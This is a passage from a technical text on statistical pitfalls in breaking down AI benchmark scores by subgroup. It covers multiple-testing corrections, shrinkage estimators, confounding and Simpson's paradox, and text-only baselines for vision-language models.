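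The 64% figure also assumes that the strata are independent. Tests that share data usually produce fewer false alarms than independent tests, though still too many. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% if the six tests had been independent.

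### Four labels, 108 cells

Crossing labels makes both problems worse because it creates more strata to search, with fewer items in each. Three answer formats, two levels of rarity, six reasoning types and three levels of difficulty give 3 × 2 × 6 × 3 = 108 cells. A benchmark of 1,000 items then averages about nine items per cell, and at 50% accuracy each cell's score has a margin of error of more than 30 points. If 5% of the items are rare, there are only 50 items for the 54 rare cells. Even if each item is equally likely to fall in any of those cells, about 21 of them will be empty.

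A researcher can also group items by only some of the labels, for example by taking all rare open-ended items together. Including these broader groups, the four labels define 335 possible strata. If each had enough items for a proper test and no real effects existed, about 17 would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) shows that crossing labels can leave subgroups too small to detect a difference. The study compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using a test set of about 50,000 patients and 158 subgroups named in advance. Of the groups defined by a single label, 75% were large enough to detect the chosen difference. The share fell to 31.3% for groups defined by two crossed labels and to zero for those defined by three.

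Heart patients aged 80 or over scored highest of the subgroups on the study's index, which combines the gap between the models with the death rate, but there were only 581 of them, too few by the study's standard. The full group of 3,386 heart patients scored lower, but it was the only group in which the study found both a clear gap and enough data. Adu Bonsu also reports that the ranking of subgroups on one part of the data had almost no correlation (0.03) with a ranking on another part. This probably overstates how unstable the ranking is, because the second ranking used only the gap.

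### Naming strata in advance, correcting and confirming

The simplest protection against chance gaps is to name the strata before seeing any results. A single comparison named in advance needs no correction for multiple testing. Naming 20 strata still means running 20 tests, so a long list gives much less protection than a short one. The drawback is that a plan can include only the strata its author thought of.

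A correction for multiple tests requires stronger evidence from each test. Bonferroni's method divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 strata, each needs a p-value below 0.25%, or a result about 3.0 standard errors from the expected value instead of 1.96. For a stratum of 50 items, the shortfall from an expected 70% would have to reach about 20 points instead of 13. The correction therefore reduces false alarms but misses more real weaknesses.

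*Holm's* method controls the same risk and misses fewer real effects. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) uses it to compare all 28 pairs of eight VLMs. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 28, the next by 27, and so on, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. The more lenient *Benjamini–Hochberg* method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a list of leads for further testing. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) applies it to more than 15 comparisons of models on 200 images.

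Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which differences between models are significant. Mandujano Reyes compared six small language models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software package for these tests, to reanalyse nine models' published scores on 14,042 questions from MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, would have been significant without correction but were not after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so could not run a paired test, which might have found some of these gaps significant.

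Chandrahas stresses that the count must include every comparison the researcher made, not only the ones in the final report. That is hard if the researcher tried many slices without keeping track of them.

Researchers can correct the intervals instead of the p-values. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of image generators, reports 36 estimates with intervals wide enough that all of them hold at once about 95% of the time. For each bootstrap resample, it finds the largest distance, in standard errors, that any estimate moved from its original value. The 95th percentile of these distances replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96. Because every resample includes all the estimates, the method accounts for correlation between them.

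Unplanned slicing can still be useful. A radiologist used it to discover that a classifier was missing collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. Severe failures also remain statistically significant after almost any correction. If a 50-item stratum scores 30% where 70% is expected, its score is more than six standard errors too low, and a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 slices requires only about four.

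A smaller gap found by searching through slices is a hypothesis that can be tested on new items. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose the search found a slice scoring 58% when the expected score is 70%. About 120 new items would be enough to detect a true gap of that size 80% of the time. If the slice's true accuracy is 70%, its score on the new items will usually be close to 70%.

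New items can be expensive, and for a rare disease there may be none. The alternative is to search one half of the existing benchmark for gaps and test them on the other half, which makes the standard errors in each half about 1.4 times as large as in the full benchmark. All the questions about an image have to go into the same half, or the second half won't be an independent check.

### Pulling noisy scores towards a common mean

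*Shrinkage* keeps all the strata but adjusts their scores. The estimate for each stratum is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (the stratum's own score) + (1 − w) × (the common mean), where w = A/(A + SE²)

A is the variance of the true accuracies across strata. Researchers estimate it by subtracting the variance expected from sampling error from the variance of the observed scores. If true accuracies typically differ from a mean of 70% by 5 points, A is 25. If a 50-item stratum then scores 58%, that score gets a weight of about 0.37, and the stratum's estimated accuracy is about 65.5%. With 500 items, the weight would be 0.86 and the estimate about 60%. In the earlier example of 20 equally hard strata, the estimate of A would be near zero and every stratum's estimated accuracy would be close to 70%.

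*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) uses the same weights but replaces the common mean with a prediction for each topic, based on features such as the model's stated confidence. On a range of text benchmarks, this method's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the raw topic scores. Its intervals were 20% narrower, though partly because they fell short of 95% coverage. Experiments with images also favoured the method.

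Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, designed a method for crossed labels, where a small cell can borrow from cells that share some of its labels. It works in five steps:

1. Calculate each group's average error and its number of items, n.
2. Pool the variation within all the groups into one variance, σ². The noise in a group's average then has variance σ²/n.
3. Treat each group's true error as a sum of random parts. For "rare and open-ended", one part is common to all groups, one to all rare groups, one to all open-ended groups, and one belongs to this combination alone. Each kind of part has its own variance, which sets how much groups can differ in that respect.
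4. Given those variances, calculate the most probable true errors. Large groups stay close to their own averages, while small groups move towards the groups that share their labels.
5. Choose the variances that minimise *Stein's unbiased risk estimate* (SURE), which estimates the squared error without knowing the true values. It adds a measure of how far the estimates have moved from the raw averages to a measure of how closely they still follow the noise in those averages.

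The last step needs no held-out data, which matters when data are scarce. Four labels also need only 16 variances, even if they define 108 cells.

Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap by drawing small samples from large datasets and comparing its estimates with the averages over all the data. Its estimates were more accurate than those of all the alternatives tested for a classifier of patient records and a language model predicting incomes, with the data split by race, sex and age in both cases. The improvement was largest for small groups. SureMap did about as well as an older shrinkage method on speech recognition data split by sex and age.

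A second version also uses results from other organisations that have tested the same model on their own data. In a test that treated 50 US states and territories as the organisations, this typically halved the error of the raw averages, but increased it in two cases. On 20 sets of speech recordings, the error was 2 to 3.5 times smaller than with raw averages. None of these tests involved a VLM.

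Newer work suggests that shrinking scores toward a common mean may help little by itself. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. The raw scores had a typical error of 8.2 points, and shrinking them toward a common mean barely reduced it, probably because accuracy really did differ a great deal between types of task. The error fell to 5.9 points when the method also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and the grouping of the tasks into five benchmarks.

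Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases estimates towards smaller differences between groups, which can make a model look fairer than it is, and they urge readers to look at confidence intervals as well. This bias matters especially in a search for failures, and the problem is most extreme in nearly empty cells. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) simulated school assessments and found that heavy shrinkage looked accurate for cells with three or fewer students largely because the simulation had placed their true means near the overall mean.

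Suppose a model averages 80%, its strata typically differ from that by 5 points, and it gets all 10 items in a new stratum wrong. The formula gives those 10 items a weight of only 0.14, so its estimate for the stratum is 69%. But a model with a true accuracy of 69% would miss all 10 less than once in 100,000 tries. The raw count of 0 out of 10 is the better guide, and a table that printed only the shrunken estimate would hide the failure.

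## Is the label the cause of the gap?

Strata usually differ in several ways at once, so a gap far too large to be chance can still have nothing to do with the property named in the label. *Confounding* occurs when the gap comes from another property on which the strata differ.

Suppose that 90% of a benchmark's common cases are multiple-choice questions and 90% of its rare cases are open-ended, and that a model scores as follows:

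| | Common cases | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 70% | 75% |
| Open-ended | 20% | 25% |
| Overall | 65% | 30% |

The model scores 35 points lower on rare cases overall, since 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65 and 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 25 = 30. But within each format, it scores 5 points higher on rare cases. Its overall score on rare cases is lower only because most of them are in the harder format. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests language models on statistical traps, includes data in which a drug looks beneficial overall but harms patients in every age group.

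*Standardisation* removes the effect of the format mix by giving both groups the same mix. If each format gets half the weight, common cases score 45% and rare cases 50%. The same method can split the original gap into a part due to the mix and a remainder. With the rare cases' mix of formats, common cases would score 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 20 = 25%. The mix therefore adds 40 points in favour of common cases, and the remainder is 5 points in favour of rare cases.

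Any other shared mix of formats would also put rare cases 5 points ahead, because their lead is the same in both formats. If they led by 5 points on multiple choice and trailed by 5 on open-ended questions, the choice of mix would decide which group came out ahead. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) treats differences in the make-up of groups and differences in effects between subgroups as separate sources of Simpson's paradox. When the effects differ, a single adjusted figure is not very informative, and looking at each format separately is better.

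### Holding other properties fixed

The table above is a *cross-tabulation*, which splits the results by two labels at once. It requires no assumption about how rarity and format combine, but adding more labels soon makes the cells too small. Standardisation uses the same cells and adds a choice of weights. Both methods can correct only for labelled properties. If the rare images are also blurrier and nobody recorded blur, the gap still includes its effect.

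*Regression* can handle many labels at once. For right-or-wrong answers, a common form is

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ + r·(rare) + f·(open-ended) + u

where P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, and u is whatever else makes the item easy or hard. "Rare" and "open-ended" are 1 if the label applies and 0 otherwise, so r is the effect of rarity with format held fixed. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. In the example, the odds of a right answer are about 1.29 times as high for rare cases on multiple choice and 1.33 times as high on open-ended questions, so one value of r fits both formats well. The formula assumes that effects add up in this way, unless the researcher includes an extra term for the combination.

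The item term u matters because different models' answers to the same items aren't independent evidence about a label. If 20 models answer 50 rare items, they produce 1,000 answers to only 50 items, and a few faulty reference answers could lower all 20 models' scores. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in different languages, includes separate terms for models, languages and problem templates so that leftover difficulty doesn't inflate the estimated effects of language features. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) uses item terms in the same way for questions about charts.

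Item terms reduce overconfidence in the estimates, but they don't remove confounding, because the method assumes that leftover difficulty is unrelated to the labels. The regression can also fit the data poorly. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) found its regression unreliable for two VLMs and used a simpler test instead.

A regression can include less obvious properties, such as which answer is correct. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 text questions. On one set of 250 questions, two models differed by only four right answers, but one led by about 30 points when the correct answer was A, and the other led by about 35 when it was C. They then gave every model a separate term for each of 41 groups of correct answers.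 Leaving those terms out of the scores moved two models with nearly equal totals hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

If A is correct more often in one stratum than in another, a model that favours A will therefore seem better at whatever the first stratum is supposed to test. (Questions with the same correct answer may also have similar content, so the term doesn't measure only a habit of choosing certain letters.)

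*Matched pairs* don't require a formula. A researcher pairs each rare item with a common one that has the same format and question, as Mayer and colleagues did for anatomy, and compares accuracy within pairs. This assumes that the unmatched properties don't matter. The researcher also has to discard items without a match, so the result may not apply to the most unusual cases.

The most direct control is to rewrite an item so that only one property changes, as in the studies that removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. In practice, other properties often change too. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new questions about 540 images. For the hardest version, it was given the image without the original question, which was meant to remove clues in the wording. Accuracy fell from 69.3% on the original questions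 to 42.0% on these for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 49.8% to 10.0% for Phi-4 Multimodal.

The scores probably dropped because the new questions were harder. An AI rater gave them an average difficulty of 4.07 out of 5, compared with about 2.50 for the originals, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the reference answers. The images stayed the same, so they can't explain the drop. Losing clues in the wording explains little of it, because these two models and four others got only 5% to 9% of the original questions right without the images.

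### When adjustment misleads

Adjusting for more properties can remove part of the effect being measured. Suppose rare diseases are hard for a model because it saw few examples of them in training. Comparing rare and common diseases with the same number of training examples would then remove the difference that causes the failures. Jiang and colleagues attempted this comparison because it helps show whether rarity matters apart from exposure, but it is the wrong way to measure how much accuracy the model loses on rare diseases.

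Difficulty is an extreme case when researchers estimate it from how many models answer an item correctly. Rare and common items of equal difficulty will then have nearly equal accuracy by definition, so adjusting for difficulty would erase the gap whatever its cause.

Selecting items can even create confounding. Suppose a large pool of questions has equal numbers of all four combinations of rarity and format, so the two are unrelated. A filter that favours hard items keeps 10% of the common multiple-choice questions, 50% of the common open-ended ones, 50% of the rare multiple-choice ones and 90% of the rare open-ended ones. Of the questions that remain, 83% of the common ones are open-ended, compared with 64% of the rare ones. The filter has made the mix of formats differ between the two groups, which is a form of *Berkson's paradox*, where selecting on something that two properties both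 influence creates a false association between them.

If every rare case were open-ended, there would be no score for rare multiple-choice questions, so standardising to an even mix of formats would be impossible. A regression would still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that format affects rare cases as much as common ones. Writing the missing items or comparing only the open-ended ones avoids that assumption. Having very few items is almost as bad as having none. If a benchmark has 50 rare cases and only five are multiple choice, each of those five moves the standardised score for rare cases by 10 points.

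### Can the model answer without the image?

Strata can also differ in how much the text reveals about the answer. We can check this with a *text-only baseline*, which is the model's accuracy when it gets the question without the image.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a formal measure of what an image adds:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

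H is *entropy*, the uncertainty about the answer A. The first term is the uncertainty once the question Q is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the image V is also known. If both answers to a yes/no question are equally likely and the image shows which is correct, the image adds 1 bit of information. If the wording makes "yes" 90% likely, the image can add at most 0.47 bits.

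Researchers can't calculate this directly for real questions, so they compare accuracy with and without the image. Across ten domains, from chest X-rays to documents, Ahmed and colleagues found that the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. If the image adds only one point in a stratum, the score there measures almost nothing about vision, however the stratum is labeled.

Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, ran such a check on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks, using the majority vote of three open models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. They replaced each image with one from another question instead of removing it. They also tested the right image with another item's question, and swapped both to set the chance level.

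Given the right question without the right image, the models beat chance by 34.9 points on AI2D's science diagrams, 26 on GQA's everyday scenes and 11.4 on MMMU's exam questions. Given the right image without the right question, they beat chance by 41 points on MMBench, a general test, presumably by picking the option that best fitted the picture. A text-only baseline would miss this image-based shortcut. Only four of the 23 benchmarks needed both the image and the question overall. One of those four, based on the COCO photographs, still had many text clues in its questions about relative location. The models scored 54% on those questions with the wrong image, compared with 4% on the benchmark's counting questions.

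In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 VLMs on five existing pathology benchmarks with and without the microscope images. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.0% with the images and 53.5% without them, and GPT-5.4 averaged 68.1% and 46.9%. Random guessing would average 32.2%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore beat chance by about 44 points with the images and by about 21 points, almost half as much, without them.

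The baseline depends on how researchers withhold the image and what they tell the model. On one pathology test, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 35.1% with no image, about 34% to 37% with a wrong one, and 9.0% with a blank one. The blank-image score is far below chance, perhaps because the model often declined to choose an option. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. When nothing was said about the missing image, models often described one that wasn't there.

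Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without images. However, Gemini 3 Pro appears to have kept only 47% to 55% on three of those benchmarks, based on their counts. Some of the remaining accuracy also comes from random guessing, which scores 20% on questions with five options.

A model that scores at chance without the image needs the image, but it may not need the details. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models on POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a photograph. Without the image, the models scored between 50% and 57%, where chance is 50%. With 75% of the image blacked out, they scored between 76% and 81%.

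Part of the object may remain visible in the other quarter, so this result alone doesn't show that the models weren't using the visual evidence. A second test by Lan and colleagues is stronger evidence. They used an image editor to replace the object with an unrelated one, and six models still answered that the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases. Apparently the rest of the scene, such as a baseball field around a missing glove, was enough to produce that answer.

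### A false gap in visual ability

The Polish board examinations for medical specialists show how text clues can distort a comparison between strata. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) collected 286 exam questions with images. They labelled 140 as image-dominant, meaning the answer depends mainly on the image. In the other 146, the text was either sufficient alone or added clinical information of its own.

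With the images, GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning scored 83.6% on the questions with more text and 72.1% on the image-dominant ones. Without the images, it scored 82.2% and 42.9%. Adding the images gained it a net two questions in the first group and 41 in the second. The higher score in the first group is therefore very little evidence about the model's vision, and the gap doesn't show that the model is weaker when it has to rely on the image.

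Pokrywka and colleagues found that every model scored lower on image-dominant questions, which they take as a sign that models rely more on text than on images. The gap could also arise if those questions were harder. Comparing two models on the same questions is more informative. Without images, Qwen3.5-397B got 63 of the 140 image-dominant questions right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 60. With images, they got 73 and 101, respectively. Since their scores without images were almost the same, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead must come largely from how it uses the images.

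Subtracting the text-only score to isolate visual ability can replace one false gap with another. Suppose a model can answer 70% of the items in each of two strata from the image. From clues in the text, it can answer 20% of the items in the first stratum and 60% in the second, independently of which items it can answer from the image. Given both image and text, it fails only on items it can't answer either way, so it scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 76% in the first stratum and 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88% in the second. Subtracting the text-only scores leaves 56 points in the first stratum and 28 in the second, even though the model's visual ability is the same in both.

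The model's visual ability is the same in both strata, but the raw scores make it look 12 points better in the second. Subtracting the baselines leaves 56 points in the first stratum and 28 in the second, which makes it look only half as good in the second as in the first. Subtraction fails because it credits the text alone for items that the model could have answered from either the text or the image.

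A better correction in this case has the same form as the correction for guessing:

(accuracy with image − text-only accuracy) / (1 − text-only accuracy)

This is the net gain from the image as a share of the items that the model missed without it. It gives 70% for both strata. Applied to published results, it can change the conclusion considerably:

| | With image | Text only | Difference | Share of misses recovered |
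|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, counting (Madaan and colleagues) | 74% | 4% | 70 | 73% |
| COCO, relative location (Madaan and colleagues) | 88% | 54% | 34 | 74% |
| Pathology, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.6% | 30.5% | 21.1 | 30% |
| Pathology, Patho-R1-7B (Zhang and colleagues) | 63.1% | 47.8% | 15.3 | 29% |

On COCO, relative location scores 14 points higher than counting in raw accuracy but 36 points lower after subtracting the baseline, and the two are almost equal in the last column. The 4% baseline for counting is doubtful because it is well below the 22% that the models scored with both inputs swapped. The 4% is probably that low because the models counted objects in the wrong picture. Using 22% as the baseline would lower the recovered share for counting to 67%.

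Patho-R1 is Qwen2.5-VL with extra training in pathology. This training raised text-only accuracy more than accuracy with images, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it improved answers without proportionally improving the use of images. The gap between the two accuracies shrank by 5.8 points, but the share of misses recovered barely changed, so these scores don't show that the model uses images less well than before. Zhang and colleagues also found that Patho-R1's attention overlapped less with the relevant region, which is separate evidence for their view.

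The share of misses recovered is also an approximation, because it assumes that clues and visibility are unrelated. If the clues in the second invented stratum gave away only answers that the model could see anyway, the model's accuracy with the image would be 70%, and the formula would give 25% instead of the true 70%. Both corrections also use net changes. Of the Polish questions with more text, Qwen3.5-397B got 112 right without images and 111 with them. The images may have changed almost nothing, or they may have helped on 20 questions and hurt on 21. Only item-level results can distinguish these cases, and even then, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes, the output alone doesn't show whether a model that had the image used it to reach a particular answer.

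Some researchers instead delete every question that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, removing a question if any of three models got it right, and kept 23% to 26% of the questions. Luck explains a good part of the loss, because three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49% of the questions even if the text contained no clues.

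The ranking of the three models changed on two of the benchmarks, but the models that swapped places were only about five questions apart on one and ten on the other. The questions left after deletion were also selected partly because these models failed them, which is a problem for any benchmark filtered using the results of the models it tests.

### Description, prediction and cause

A stratified result can support three kinds of claim, each needing more evidence than the one before. The weakest is a description, such as "the model answered 30% of this benchmark's rare cases correctly". It needs accurate labels and grading, and it remains true even if answer format explains the whole gap.

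Predicting that the model will get about 30% of similar new cases right requires enough test items for a useful margin of error, and the model must not have seen those items in training. The new cases must also resemble the old ones in everything that affects accuracy, including format and text clues as well as rarity. The prediction doesn't require knowing why the model fails. If 90% of the new rare cases are open-ended, the unadjusted 30% is the right forecast, and the standardised 50% is far too high. If half of them come with answer options, 50% is the better forecast. Testing the model on a fresh sample from the intended source would show which forecast is closer.

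The causal claim "the model fails these cases because they are rare" means that the model would fail less often if the cases were more common and everything else stayed the same. Adjusting for other differences between rare and common cases can support this claim only as far as researchers have identified and labelled those differences. Changing the suspected cause directly gives more convincing evidence. When researchers showed rare objects to CLIP-style models more often during training, accuracy on those objects rose.

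A low text-only score is not enough on its own to show that poor vision is the cause. Altering the relevant part of the image should also change the answer, and giving the model the information it should have seen should correct many of its wrong answers, as the structured records did in ComplexityWorld.

The difference matters most when someone tries to fix the model. In the invented benchmark at the start, the model has trouble answering without a list of options, and it already does slightly better on images of rare diseases than on images of common ones. A developer who blamed the 35-point gap on rarity might spend months collecting more images of rare diseases.
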